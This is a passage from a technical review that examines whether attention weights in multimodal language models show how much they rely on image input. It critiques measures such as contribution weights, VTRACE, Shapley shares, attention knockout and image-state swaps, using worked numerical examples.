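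Using this measure, Kang and colleagues found that visual sinks contribute much less than other image tokens, despite their high weights. But Wei and colleagues found that the first five tokens still scored far higher than the rest after the correction, in every layer. Both findings can be right, because a sink can score higher than any other single token even when the other tokens jointly contribute more. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.6 and a norm of 0.2 scores 0.12. If 500 other tokens share a weight of 0.1 and have norms of 3, each scores only 0.0006, but together they score 0.30.

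Adding up norms ignores direction. Two image tokens that contribute 0.06 each would add up to 0.12 even if their vectors pointed in opposite directions and canceled completely. Cunningham and Muça Cirone deal with this by measuring how far each contribution points along the head's total output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\ \alpha_{ij} f_j\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\|f_j\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos(o_i, f_j)$$

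Here $o_i$ is the output after projection. These contribution weights sum to one over all tokens, like attention weights, but they can be negative. In the example, suppose that all the image's vectors point one way and all the question's vectors point one way. The result depends on the angle between them:

| Direction of the image's vectors relative to the question's | Image contribution | Question contribution |
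|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Perpendicular | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| Opposite | −0.67 | 1.67 |

The head's image share is 0.6 in all three cases. In the last case, the image reduces the output from 0.30 to 0.18. The image's attention and norm would not show this reduction.

Direction made a large difference in Llama-3.1-8B. For tokens after the first, attention weights alone explained 45 percent of the variance in contribution weights. Multiplying them by the norm raised this to 58 percent, and multiplying them by the cosine instead raised it to 83 percent. For the first token, attention weights explained only 8 percent.

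Those percentages compare contribution weights with the quantities used to compute them, so they don't show that the measure is faithful. In a separate test, Cunningham and Muça Cirone set the projected values of selected tokens to zero in four text models. Zeroing the tokens with the highest contribution weights harmed predictions more than zeroing those with the highest attention or norm-weighted attention. They left sinks out of this comparison, so the result applies only to ordinary tokens.

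### Why a large contribution may contain no information about the image

Suppose an image token has a long value vector that is the same for every photograph. The head copies a lot from it, but nothing about the photograph in front of the model. To see this in the head's output, split each image token's projected value into a part $c$ that would be the same for any picture and a part $d_j$ that depends on this one. The image's contribution is

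$$\sum_{j \in I} \alpha_j f_j = s\,c + \sum_{j \in I} \alpha_j d_j$$

where $s$ is the head's image share. If $c$ has norm 3, every $d_j$ has norm 0.1 and $s$ is 0.4, the constant part contributes 1.2 and the part specific to the picture at most 0.04. If the $d_j$ were all zero, replacing a banana with a cherry could change the head's output only by changing its attention weights.

Many tokens from real images hardly vary from one image to another. Fan and colleagues found that visual sinks from different photographs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 before entering the first layer. Another large group of tokens, which they call dead, also varied little between images but attracted little attention. Together, sinks and dead tokens made up about 40 percent of the image input.

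VTRACE, a method that Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Tracing the Evidence*, subtracts a shared component before scoring each token. For token $i$ in modality $M$, either image or text, it subtracts the mean projected value of that modality:

$$\tilde f_i = f_i - \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{r \in M} f_r$$

It then scales $\tilde f_i$ by the attention weight and measures how far the result points along the attention block's total update at the receiving position. It adds up these values across the heads in each layer, sets negative totals to zero, and averages over layers. Finally, it follows the scores from token to token, including through the words of the model's reasoning.

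VTRACE takes the mean over the tokens of a single input, so this mean doesn't isolate $c$. Subtracting it leaves the information that distinguishes a patch from the others in the same image. In a photograph of a plain yellow wall, nearly every patch contains "yellow", so the subtraction removes "yellow" even though that is what the picture shows. A sink with the same vector in every photograph still differs from the other patches, so part of its vector remains. Removing what is common to all pictures would require an average over many images.

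The subtraction helped only slightly in tests with Qwen3-VL-8B. Yuan and colleagues removed tokens from the highest-ranked down and tracked how fast the likelihood of the model's original response fell. With image and text tokens ranked together, the area under the likelihood curve (lower is better) was 0.187 for the full method, 0.200 without the subtraction, and 0.273 without the tracing through intermediate tokens.

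VTRACE also doesn't use attention to decide how much the image matters overall. Yuan and colleagues replace the image tokens, the text tokens, or both with padding and measure the drop in the log-probability of the response. If $D_I$, $D_T$ and $D_{IT}$ are the three drops, the image's part is

$$\varphi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T)$$

The image's part is the average of the drop from removing the image while the text is present and the further drop from removing it after the text is gone. If removing the image causes a drop of 2, removing the text a drop of 6, and removing both a drop of 9, the image's part is the average of 2 and 3, which is 2.5 out of 9, or 28 percent. VTRACE then rescales the image scores so that their total matches this percentage, whatever total the attention-based calculation gave.

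## How token count and token type change the image share

Attention weights sum to 1, so adding text tokens lowers the image share. Suppose the exponentiated scores in one head sum to 400 for the image tokens and 600 for the text tokens, so the image share is 40 percent. The model then writes 1,000 more tokens, each with an exponentiated score of 1. The sum of the exponentiated scores doubles to 2,000 and the image share falls to 20 percent, although the image tokens' scores have not changed.

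The drop in image share partly reflects a real change, because this head now copies half as much from the image. But the same drop would occur for any picture and question with these totals, whether or not the answer depended on the image. Attention to the original text also halves, from 60 to 30 percent.

### Separating token count from the match between query and key

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Allocation Before Ranking*, derive an exact way to separate the effect of token count from the rest. They studied models that take audio and video, but the mathematics is the same for images and text. Write the key of each token in modality $M$ as the modality's average key $c_M$ plus a remainder $\epsilon_j$. Leaving out the constant $\sqrt{d_k}$, the total attention from a query $q$ to that modality is

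$$A_M = \frac{1}{Z}\; n_M \; e^{\,q \cdot c_M}\; r_M, \qquad r_M = \frac{1}{n_M}\sum_{j \in M} e^{\,q \cdot \epsilon_j}$$

Here $Z$ is the sum of all the exponentiated scores and $n_M$ is the number of tokens. The factor $e^{q \cdot c_M}$ depends on how well the query matches the average key, and $r_M$ is large when a few tokens match much better than the average. In the per-token ratio of text to image, both $Z$ and the token counts cancel:

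$$\frac{A_T / n_T}{A_I / n_I} = e^{\,q \cdot (c_T - c_I)}\;\frac{r_T}{r_I}$$

So for one query in one head, repeating the image tokens can't change the per-token ratio if the scores stay fixed. Take 100 text tokens with exponentiated scores of 4 and 100 image tokens with exponentiated scores of 1, then repeat the image tokens ten times:

| Measure | 100 image tokens | 1,000 image tokens |
|---|---|---|
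| Image share | 20% | 71% |
| Attention per text token | 0.0080 | 0.0029 |
| Attention per image token | 0.0020 | 0.0007 |
| Per-token ratio (MDI) | 4 | 4 |
| AEI for text | 1.6 | 3.1 |

The extra tokens reduce the attention on each text token and each image token by the same proportion. The AEI still nearly doubles because the text's share of the tokens falls faster than its share of attention. As the number of image tokens grows, the AEI approaches the per-token ratio, rising if that ratio is above 1 and falling if it is below 1.

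### Repeating the same tokens

Wu and colleagues attribute text dominance largely to dilution. In their account, images, audio and video become many tokens with overlapping content, so attention spreads thinly over them and favors the more compact text. To test this, they kept the text prompt fixed and repeated the non-text tokens 5 or 10 times. They did this with a speech-emotion task, a time-series task and a graph task, but not with images. These are the results for the last two layers:

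| Model | Copies | Per-token ratio (MDI) | AEI for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio-7B (audio) | 1 | 1.16 | 1.08 |
| | 5 | 6.73 | 4.31 |
| | 10 | 8.70 | 5.09 |
| ChatTS-14B (time series) | 1 | 3.52 | 1.37 |
| | 5 | 9.28 | 3.03 |
| | 10 | 16.25 | 5.13 |
| GraphGPT-7B (graph) | 1 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| | 5 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| | 10 | 1.35 | 1.14 |

The per-token ratio rose in all three models, and GraphGPT went from giving more attention per graph token to giving more per text token. This can't happen within a single head if the scores are fixed, so either something else changed or the averaging caused it.

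Some of the rise in the AEI is arithmetic. If ChatTS behaved like a single attention head with fixed scores, ten copies would raise its AEI from 1.37 to about 3.2; the reported value is 5.13. GraphGPT's AEI starts below 1, so the same calculation gives a fall from 0.90 to about 0.54, but it rose to 1.14.

Wu and colleagues average the attention weights over heads before they calculate the per-token ratio of text to audio attention, and this could explain part of the rise in the ratio. The ratio can rise even when every score in every head stays fixed. Suppose there are 100 text tokens and 100 audio tokens. Text gets 10 percent of the attention and audio 90 percent in one head, and the shares are reversed in a second head. The averages are equal, so the ratio is 1. If the input instead contains ten copies of the audio, or 1,000 audio tokens, the audio share rises to 99 percent in the first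 head and 53 percent in the second. Text then has an average share of 24 percent, and the per-token ratio is 3.2.

The combined ratio rises because it is an average of the heads' own ratios, weighted by how much attention each head gives to the non-text tokens. Extra copies increase the relative weight of heads that favor text, so some rise is guaranteed whenever the heads' ratios differ, as they do in real models. Published averages don't show how much of the reported rise comes from this change in weighting.

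The scores probably changed too. Repetition changes the distance between tokens, and the copies attend to one another, which alters their vectors in later layers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that repeated tokens may affect position encoding or normalization. In the first two layers, where the copies have had little chance to change, ten copies raised the ratio by a factor of 1.6 in ChatTS, 2.2 in GraphGPT and 2.7 in Qwen2-Audio. In the last two layers, the factors were 4.6, 6.8 and 7.5. The larger increase in the late layers fits changes that build up through the model, although it could also arise if heads differ more there.

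A cleaner test would give all the copies the same position numbers and calculate the ratio separately for each head of the first layer. The ratio should then stay constant for the same query. A rise in later layers would suggest that the vectors had changed, since averaging over heads could not have caused it.

Token count also poorly explains the differences between models before any repetition. ChatTS had about 33 time-series tokens per example and GraphGPT about 25 graph tokens, yet their ratios were 3.52 and 0.20. Wu and colleagues suggest that each graph token contains more information, and that time-series prompts put essential details in the text. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment didn't measure information density separately from attention.

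Adding real content can have a similar effect to repetition. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B 12, 16 or 20 frames of the same video, which increased the number of video tokens from 864 to 1,440. Attention per video token, relative to attention per audio token, fell from 0.215 to 0.179. Because there were two-thirds more video tokens, total attention to video relative to audio must have risen by about 39 percent. The test covered only three clips, but it illustrates how a change to the input can make a modality look more neglected per token even as the total attention to it rises.

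### Removing image tokens

If extra tokens raise the per-token ratio, removing tokens should lower it. Wu and colleagues tested this with images, using LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMMU-Pro. They compared random removal with FastV and with FasterVLM, a method that keeps the image tokens with the most attention from a summary token in the vision encoder. With 90 percent of the image tokens removed, the results were:

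| Image tokens removed | Late-layer per-token ratio (MDI) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.63 | 33.23% |
| 90%, FasterVLM | 3.46 | 33.70% |
| 90%, FastV | 3.51 | 33.35% |
| 90%, at random | 3.49 | 30.29% |

The ratio fell from 15.63 to 3.46, while the model's accuracy rose by less than half a point. If the ratio measured reliance on images, that fall would mean the model had become far less dominated by text. Removing tokens at random lowered the ratio just as much but reduced accuracy by about three points, so the ratio didn't show whether useful image tokens had been kept or discarded.

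Although the per-token ratio shifted toward the image, the total image share probably fell. Combining the ratios with the average token counts gives an image share of about 24 percent before FasterVLM's pruning and 12 percent after it. These are rough estimates, since Wu and colleagues report 28 percent for the unpruned model.

MMMU-Pro is hard for this model, so its accuracy has little room to fall. On 500 questions from the easier MMBench, accuracy was 73.4 percent with all image tokens, 73.6 percent after informed removal of 75 percent of them, and 70.6 percent after random removal of the same number. Wu and colleagues also halved the video tokens in Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions from the video benchmark MVBench. Keeping the most attended tokens lowered the ratio from 524 to 272 and raised accuracy from 61 to 64 percent. Keeping random tokens lowered the ratio to 314 and accuracy to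 58 percent.

These results, like those in the FastV paper, suggest that many image tokens are redundant, but they don't suggest that lowering the ratio makes a model rely more on the image.

Guo and colleagues also found that attention totals barely depended on how they reduced the number of video tokens. They either merged similar tokens or dropped tokens at random. When the same number remained, audio's share of the attention differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between the two methods. Keeping fewer video tokens raised audio's share by 9 points.

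### Different keys for images and text

The factor $e^{q \cdot (c_T - c_I)}$ depends on token type, not token count. If every text key's score with a query were exactly 2.75 higher than every image key's, text tokens would get 15.6 times as much attention per token as image tokens for every picture, which is almost exactly LLaVA's late-layer ratio.

In *MaLoRA*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared the keys of image and text tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They used maximum mean discrepancy, a measure that is zero when two distributions are identical. In an early layer, the discrepancy between image keys and text keys was 0.57 to 0.95, depending on the model and benchmark. Between two halves of the keys from the same modality, it was at most 0.09. The same matrix produces both kinds of key, so the difference comes from the matrix's input vectors.

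They argue that text pretraining shaped the model's queries to match text keys, which would explain low attention to images. A gap between text keys and image keys doesn't establish this, because two sets of keys can be far apart and still match a query equally well. Testing the claim requires comparing the queries with the average text key and the average image key, as Guo and colleagues did for audio and video. At layer 3 of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, all 645 query tokens they examined pointed more toward the average audio key than the average video key, even though the questions required the video.

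Zheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the models with a penalty on the distance between image and text keys. Attention from text to image rose in most layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B, especially the early ones. This supports their explanation, but they compared attention with the original model, not with a model fine-tuned on the same data without the penalty, so ordinary fine-tuning may have caused some of the rise. Ordinary fine-tuning accounted for much of the gain in MMBench accuracy, which rose from 72.5 percent to 80.3 with ordinary fine-tuning and to 82.8 with their method.

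The preference for one modality's keys can change with the content, because the keys depend on it. Guo and colleagues replaced the audio in 30 clips with silence, which left the number of audio tokens unchanged. The ratio of video to audio attention in the middle layers rose about sixfold. White noise raised it about fivefold, while real audio from another clip raised it only by a factor of 1.7.

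Attention per token responded less to what the question needed. Video tokens received more attention per token than audio tokens in 12.1 percent of the combinations of clip and layer when the question required the video, and in 5.5 percent when it required the audio. The change is in the right direction, but a researcher who took higher attention as a sign of reliance would usually conclude that the model relied on audio in both cases.

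### Replacing image tokens with text tokens

*Process then Retrieve* tests the effect of token type more directly. For each of 100 captioned pictures, the researchers selected eight meaningful words from the caption and found the image token closest to each word at the input of PaliGemma-3B. They replaced only those image tokens with the word tokens and measured attention to the eight positions before and after the swap.

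Attention to these positions rose in the early, middle and late layers. After the replacement, it was mostly between 0.002 and 0.004 per position in the late layers, while the average image token in this model never received more than about 0.0013 in any layer. Attention to the replaced positions also rose in Qwen2-VL-2B and PaliGemma2-10B.

The paper explains the language model's low attention to image tokens by their semantic density. On this view, the vision encoder has already worked out most of their meaning, so they need little further processing, while word tokens are raw and need more. The paper argues that the replacement preserves the meaning, so a change in meaning can't explain the rise.

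That last step is doubtful because the closest word to an image token may still be far from it, as Kim and colleagues found in a LLaVA-style model. Replacing a patch of a dog with the word "dog" could change its meaning considerably.

One rival explanation is that an inserted word attracts attention because it is repeated. The paper describes prompts in which the caption follows the image, so an inserted "dog" would appear again in the caption, and language models often attend to earlier copies of a word. Another explanation is that word tokens produce text-like keys, which may match the model's queries better regardless of how much processing the tokens need.

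Different replacements could separate these explanations. Using words that appear nowhere in the prompt would remove the effect of repetition. Text vectors from a late layer of the model would be semantically dense but still textual, so if the density explanation is right, they should attract less attention than raw words.

The density account also conflicts with Wu and colleagues' account. They propose that graph tokens attract more attention because each contains a lot of information, whereas *Process then Retrieve* proposes that image tokens attract less attention because they are already rich in meaning. The two papers may mean different things by density, but until someone measures density independently, it can explain either high or low attention.

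### Position in the sequence

Many language models use rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. The attention score between two tokens then depends partly on the distance between them, and it tends to be lower when they are far apart. Image patches usually enter the sequence row by row from the top, so the bottom of the image is closest to a question that comes after the image.

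*Token Pruning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) found that image tokens near the end of the image sequence received significantly more attention in 8,910 examples from POPE. *Multi-Cue Adaptive Visual Token Pruning for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found almost the same pattern in captioning and in questions about text in pictures, which suggests that the pattern depends little on the task. *ASAP* (2026) attributes the bias to rotary encoding and describes a model that was asked to count cars using only the most attended image tokens. Those tokens came from the bottom of the picture, so the model missed a distant third car.

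Later image tokens may attract attention because they contain more information, as well as because of distance. Under a causal mask, each one can take information from all the image tokens before it.

Position can also affect the balance between modalities. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, blocks of audio and video alternate and the largest audio block is close to the question. Guo and colleagues compared audio and video tokens at equal distances from the question:

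| Layer | Video-to-audio attention per token, all distances | Same, at equal distances |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.48 | 0.99 |
| 14 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| 19 | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Distance explained nearly all of the audio advantage in layer 7 but only a small part of it in layers 14 and 19. A simple curve in which attention declines with distance explained at most 3.6 percent of the variance in any layer, so researchers can't correct for position by dividing by a standard decay. In a LLaVA-style prompt, the question is also closer than the image to the position that produces the answer. Researchers usually can't make a similar comparison at equal distances there, because the image and the question occupy separate stretches of the sequence.

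Image tokens can receive attention when they represent no part of the photograph. Some programs pad a wide photograph with blank strips to make it square. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that tokens from padded regions can have extreme activations and receive inflated attention. The same photograph could therefore have a different image share with and without padding.

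## Tests that remove or replace the image information

The share of attention on image tokens can change with padding, prompt length or token order, even if the model gets the same information from the image. To find out whether an answer depends on the image, a researcher has to change the image information and see whether the answer changes. Several tests do this, but they don't all estimate the same quantity.

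Some tests estimate the image's total effect on the output, through all paths in the model. Others estimate the direct effect of one route, such as attention from the last prompt token to the image tokens. Tests that replace one picture with another estimate the effect of the picture's content, separately from the effect of having a picture at all.

| Test | What the researcher changes | What it estimates |
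|---|---|---|
| Image removal | Deletes or blanks the image | Total effect of having the image |
| Image swap | Puts in another image | Total effect of the image's content |
| Visual Information Gain | Blurs the image | Total effect on the loss for a given answer |
| Shapley-based share | Removes many combinations of tokens | Total effect, divided between image and text |
| Attention knockout | Blocks attention to the image tokens | Direct effect of one route |
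| Image-state swap | Replaces the image tokens' stored keys and values | Effect of content through one route |

### Removing or swapping the whole image

The researcher runs the model twice with the same question $q$, once with the image $I$ and once with a replacement $I^*$, and compares the log-probability of an answer $a$:

$$\Delta = \log p(a \mid q, I) - \log p(a \mid q, I^*)$$

The result depends on how the image information is removed or replaced. Deleting the image tokens shortens the prompt and moves the question to earlier positions. It can also make the model give the same answer every time, as in *Seeing without Looking*, where LLaVA answered "no" to every item. Gray squares, noise or vectors of zeros keep the positions the same, but the model may never have received such input in training. Another photograph is more natural input, but if both photographs show yellow bananas,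 swapping them won't change the answer to a question about the bananas' color.

Many papers report accuracy instead of log-probability, which can hide an effect. If removing the image makes 20 right answers wrong and 20 wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same although 40 answers changed.

Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2025), in *On the Risk of Misleading Reports*, tested six open-weight models on medical diagnosis. Each input paired a chest X-ray or an eye scan with the patient's report or clinical notes. The researchers replaced either the image or the text with that of a patient with the opposite diagnosis, and still counted the original diagnosis as correct.

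Replacing the text lowered accuracy to far below chance. On the X-rays, more than 60% of predictions changed from right to wrong for both Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5. Replacing the image had little effect.

If the swaps cover both diagnoses, swapping the text and swapping the image both produce an image and a text that contradict each other. The two tests then differ only in which answer counts as correct, so a model that always followed the text would be wrong after every text swap and right after every image swap. The experiment is good evidence that the models usually follow the text when it contradicts the image, but it doesn't show that they ignore the image when the two agree or when the text is inconclusive, as it sometimes was in these datasets.

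Following the text may also be reasonable, since the text is a report by a radiologist who had seen the X-ray. Many of the models did badly with images alone, so they may have relied on the text because they couldn't interpret the X-rays.

Restrepo and colleagues also measured attention, after setting the weight on the first token to zero. In the one case they present, attention to the image tokens stayed fairly stable from one generated word to the next, while attention to the text tokens varied. They consider this consistent with the image having little influence. But steady attention to a patch that shows the disease would produce the same pattern, so this case is weak evidence on whether attention matches the results of the swaps.

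### Visual Information Gain

Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Focusing Where Vision Matters*, measure how much the image helps a model predict a given answer. Visual Information Gain, or VIG, is the average drop in the loss over the answer's $T$ tokens:

$$\mathrm{VIG} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Bigl[\log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q, I) - \log p(a_t \mid a_{<t}, q)\Bigr]$$

For the term without the image, the model receives a blurred version of the image. The model is LLaVA-1.5-7B after its first training stage, before it has learned to follow instructions about images.

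In one example, the answer describes a white cat sitting on the floor next to his bowl. With a matching photograph, the gain is 0.923, which means the image makes the answer's tokens about 2.5 times as likely on average. The gain falls to 0.409 with a photograph of a cat that isn't white, and to −0.520 with a photograph of a dog. Gains also differ between words. In LLaVA's training data, the image lowers the loss by 6.08 for one instance of "black", making that word over 400 times as likely, but by only 0.03 for one instance of "a".

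The gain measures support for one particular answer, so a model can rely heavily on an image and still have a negative gain. This can happen when a picture of a blue strawberry makes the usual color, "red", less likely.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a large effect. If the image adds 6.08 for a color word and 0.02 for each of nine other words, the average gain for the answer is 0.63. The model also receives the earlier part of the answer when it predicts each token, so a color word that appears twice may have a large gain the first time and almost none the second.

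Lee and Hwang found that VIG was mostly positive on COCO captions, centered near zero on the object questions in POPE, and mostly negative on GQA and ScienceQA. They interpret these differences as evidence of how much each benchmark depends on vision. That's doubtful for POPE, since a model can't reliably tell whether a picture contains a dog without seeing the picture. A VIG near zero may instead mean that this partly trained model used the image poorly, or that positive and negative gains canceled out. VIG therefore depends on both the model and the dataset.

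### When the text also contains the answer

Suppose a prompt contains a photograph of a yellow banana and the sentence "The banana is yellow," followed by a question about the banana's color. The model can answer "yellow" from either the photograph or the sentence, so removing only one of them doesn't change the answer, although the model may have used both. This redundancy also affects the clinical study, because a report often restates what the X-ray shows.

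Removing both at once reveals the shared information. VTRACE, the method by Yuan and colleagues, does this when it combines the drops from removing the image ($D_I$), the text ($D_T$) and both ($D_{IT}$). Its formula is the Shapley value for two parts. A Shapley value comes from game theory and averages what a part adds over every order in which the parts could be put together. With a total drop of 6, four simple cases look like this:

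| Where the answer comes from | $D_I$ | $D_T$ | $D_{IT}$ | Image's value | Text's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Text only | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Both are necessary | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Unlike removing the image alone, the Shapley value gives the image credit when the text contains the same information. But the last two rows have the same Shapley values, even though the image is necessary in only one of them. Reporting all three drops avoids this problem.

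*MM-SHAP*, which Parcalabescu and Frank published in 2022, applies Shapley values to individual tokens. For token $j$ among $n$ tokens $N$, with $f(S)$ as the model's output when it receives only the tokens in $S$, the value is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{j\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The image's share is then the sum of the absolute values for image tokens, divided by the sum for all tokens:

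$$\frac{\sum_{j \in I} |\phi_j|}{\sum_{j \in N} |\phi_j|}$$

Taking absolute values stops opposing effects from canceling. In the earlier example of the banana's peel and green stem, the image's contribution counts as 5 instead of 1. The exact calculation needs the output for every combination of tokens, and each extra token doubles the number of combinations, so researchers estimate the values from a sample of them. Many of these combinations are also unnatural, such as half a question with a few scattered patches.

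Parcalabescu and Frank's 2024 follow-up, *Do Vision & Language Decoders Use Images and Text Equally?*, extends the approach to models that generate text by computing a separate set of Shapley values for each generated token. Restrepo and colleagues cite both papers for the claim that such models frequently overlook image content in favor of text. A low image share on this measure doesn't establish that alone, because the question's tokens get credit for specifying what the model has to answer. The image can therefore have half the total or less even when the answer would be impossible without it.

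Redundancy between the image and the text can also make attention and removal tests disagree. If a model attends heavily to the image but removing the image changes nothing, attention may still have correctly indicated that the model used the image, because the text could have supplied the same information after the removal. Low image attention with a large removal effect is harder to explain by redundancy, since a copy of the answer in the text would make the effect smaller.

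### Attention knockout

Attention knockout leaves the image in the prompt but stops selected query positions, such as the last prompt token, from attending to it in selected layers. In those layers, the researcher sets these positions' attention scores for the image tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. The softmax then gives the image tokens zero weight and scales up the remaining weights so that they sum to one.

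With $s$ again as a head's image share, and $u$ and $w$ as the averages of what it copies from the image and from everything else, the head's output goes from $su + (1-s)w$ to $w$. The change has the size

$$\|s\,(u-w)\|$$

If the program sets the weights to zero after the softmax without rescaling the others, the output is $(1-s)w$ and the size of the change is $\|su\|$. The two versions can give different results, so researchers have to report which one they used.

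Rescaling increases the influence of the other tokens. Suppose a head puts 0.40 of its weight on the image, 0.50 on the first token and 0.10 on the question. After the knockout, the first token has 0.83 and the question 0.17. The head loses the image's contribution and also receives two-thirds more from the question, and either change could affect the answer. In a head with an image share of 0.90, the other weights become ten times as large.

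The formula also contains the image share, so for the same $u$ and $w$, a head with twice the image share changes twice as much under knockout, even if it copies nothing specific to the photograph. Some correlation between image attention and the size of this change therefore follows from the formula, and it isn't independent evidence that the model relies on what the picture shows.

Knockout can also understate reliance. Blocking attention to the image in one layer may have no effect if the model gets the same information in another layer. Blocking attention only from the last token leaves the text-mediated route open, because the last token can still get image information from the question tokens. If blocking a route has no effect, the route wasn't necessary, but the model may still have used it.

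In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) compared attention with knockout in text-only models. They optimized a single input vector until a language model with fixed weights could reproduce a passage from it. For Llama-3.1-8B, these passages averaged 1,438 tokens. Like an image token, the vector doesn't correspond to a word. Adding it to the prompt lowered accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks, even when the prompt still contained the original passage.

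Masking the vector's interactions in the early layers restored the model's abilities. The vector attracted 20 to 60 percent of the attention in intermediate layers, and the late layers carried the most attention but had little causal effect. Tarasov and colleagues conclude that the concentrated attention was a symptom of the damage, not its cause. These vectors are much more artificial than image tokens, so the result shows what can happen in a transformer, not what usually happens with images.

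### Image-state swaps

An image-state swap separates the effect of a picture's content from the effect of having image tokens at all, which knockout can't do. The researcher runs the same prompt with two images of the same size, such as a yellow banana and a green one, then replaces the keys and values the model stored for the yellow banana's image tokens with the green banana's. Under a causal mask, these keys and values don't depend on a question that comes after the image, so the researcher can reuse them with other questions.

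A researcher can swap the image tokens of a yellow banana for those of a green one and ask the model what color the banana is. The timing determines what the swap tests. Swapping before the model processes the question amounts to replacing the whole image. If the swap comes after the question tokens have taken information from the yellow banana, only later positions can read the green one. An answer of "green" then shows that the model got the color directly from the image tokens.

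An answer of "yellow" is harder to interpret because the color may have come through the question tokens, or the model may have defaulted to a common answer without using the image. The researcher therefore first has to check that replacing the whole image changes the answer to "green".

Replacing the keys as well as the values can change where the model attends. Replacing only the values keeps the attention weights fixed in the layer where the swap takes place. Split each projected value, as before, into a part $c$ shared by all pictures and a part $d_j$ specific to this one. If $d_j'$ is the specific part for the other picture, the head's output changes by

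$$\sum_{j \in I} \alpha_j\,(d_j' - d_j)$$

The constant part $c$ cancels when the values are swapped for those of a second picture. In the earlier example, where $c$ has norm 3, each $d_j$ has norm 0.1 and the image share is 0.4, blocking the image could remove a vector of norm up to 1.24. If the second picture's specific parts are equally small, swapping the values changes the output by at most 0.08. If blocking had a large effect and swapping had almost none, that would mean the head depends on something at the image positions but very little on which picture is shown.

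In the *VisiPruner* experiments, Fan and colleagues tested the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5-7B. Accuracy fell when they blocked the image in those layers, but hardly changed when they moved all the image attention there to a single, arbitrary image token.

A swap partway through also gives the model contradictory information, since the question tokens may contain "yellow" while the image tokens contain "green". The answer then depends partly on how the model resolves the conflict, much as in the clinical study. If the model gives neither color, the swap may have disrupted its processing.

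### Per-token attention and the cost of losing the image

Wu and colleagues report a case in which attention and image removal point in opposite directions. They sorted MMMU-Pro questions by LLaVA-1.5-7B's per-token ratio of text to image attention, divided them into five equal buckets, and removed all the image tokens. Here are the two extremes:

| Per-token ratio | Accuracy with image | Accuracy without image | Cost of removal |
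|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.8 (most attention per image token, relative to text) | 15% | 20% | −5 points |
| 6.0 to 15.6 (least) | 30% | 10% | 20 points |

The image mattered most where the model gave it the least attention per token. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that attention is poorly aligned with what the task needs, though they advise caution because the result comes from one model and one benchmark.

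The paper doesn't give the size of the buckets, but every accuracy it reports for them is a multiple of 5 points, which suggests 20 questions each. If so, removing the image led to a net loss of four right answers in the top bucket and a net gain of one in the bottom bucket. Suppose exactly four answers in the top bucket changed, all from right to wrong. If removal were equally likely to help or hurt, four changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight. The evidence would be weaker if additional answers changed in opposite directions and canceled out, and stronger if the buckets were larger.

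The length of the text could also explain the order. LLaVA-1.5 always has 576 image tokens, while the number of text tokens, 117 on average, varies from question to question. The per-token ratio is

$$\mathrm{MDI} = \frac{576}{n_T}\cdot\frac{A_T}{A_I}$$

If a model divided its attention between text and image in the same way for every question, shorter questions would have higher ratios. Short questions may also need the image more. A model can't answer "What is shown here?" without the image, but a long question may include enough background for it to guess the answer.

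More text normally attracts more attention, which would offset the effect of length. But the offset is incomplete if much of the text's attention goes to the first token, however long the question is. Suppose the first token has an exponentiated score of 400, every other text token 0.4 and every image token 1:

| | Short question | Long question |
|---|---|---|
| Text tokens | 61 | 301 |
| Per-token ratio | 7.0 | 1.7 |
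| Image share | 58% | 53% |

The short question would go in the bucket with the least attention per image token and the long one in the bucket with the most, even though the short question has the higher image share. The buckets therefore don't show that the model needed the image most when its total attention to the image was lowest.

Wu and colleagues don't report text length for each bucket, so the explanation is untested. They could check it by sorting the questions by image share, or by comparing questions of the same length. They would also need to say which layers they used. Their late-layer ratio for this model on MMMU-Pro averages 15.63, about the same as the highest ratio in any bucket, so the buckets must use different layers or different questions.

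The paper also gives two examples in which length doesn't explain the difference in ratio. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered one biology question correctly with 54 percent of its attention on the image and a ratio of 2.3, and another incorrectly with 28 percent and a ratio of 7.1. Both sets of figures imply about 2.7 image tokens per text token, so the ratios differ because the model divided its attention differently. But these are two selected examples, and the paper doesn't report how the model answered these questions without the image.

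### Image attention in diffusion models

*Visual Information-Guided Parallel Decoding for Diffusion Multimodal Large Language Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) found that attention and image removal gave consistent results about reliance on the image. A diffusion language model starts with an answer made entirely of blanks and fills in some of them at each step, in any order, so it can predict a word in the middle of a caption from the words on both sides.

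The experiment used 100 photographs from COCO. While the model filled in a caption, the researchers recorded each chosen position's image share in the last layer, averaged over heads. They then blanked one word of the finished caption at a time and ran the model again with the image tokens' vectors set to zero. If the model's prediction for the blanked word changed, they counted that word as visually grounded. Words with higher image shares were more often grounded, but the paper shows this only in a plot and doesn't give the proportions.

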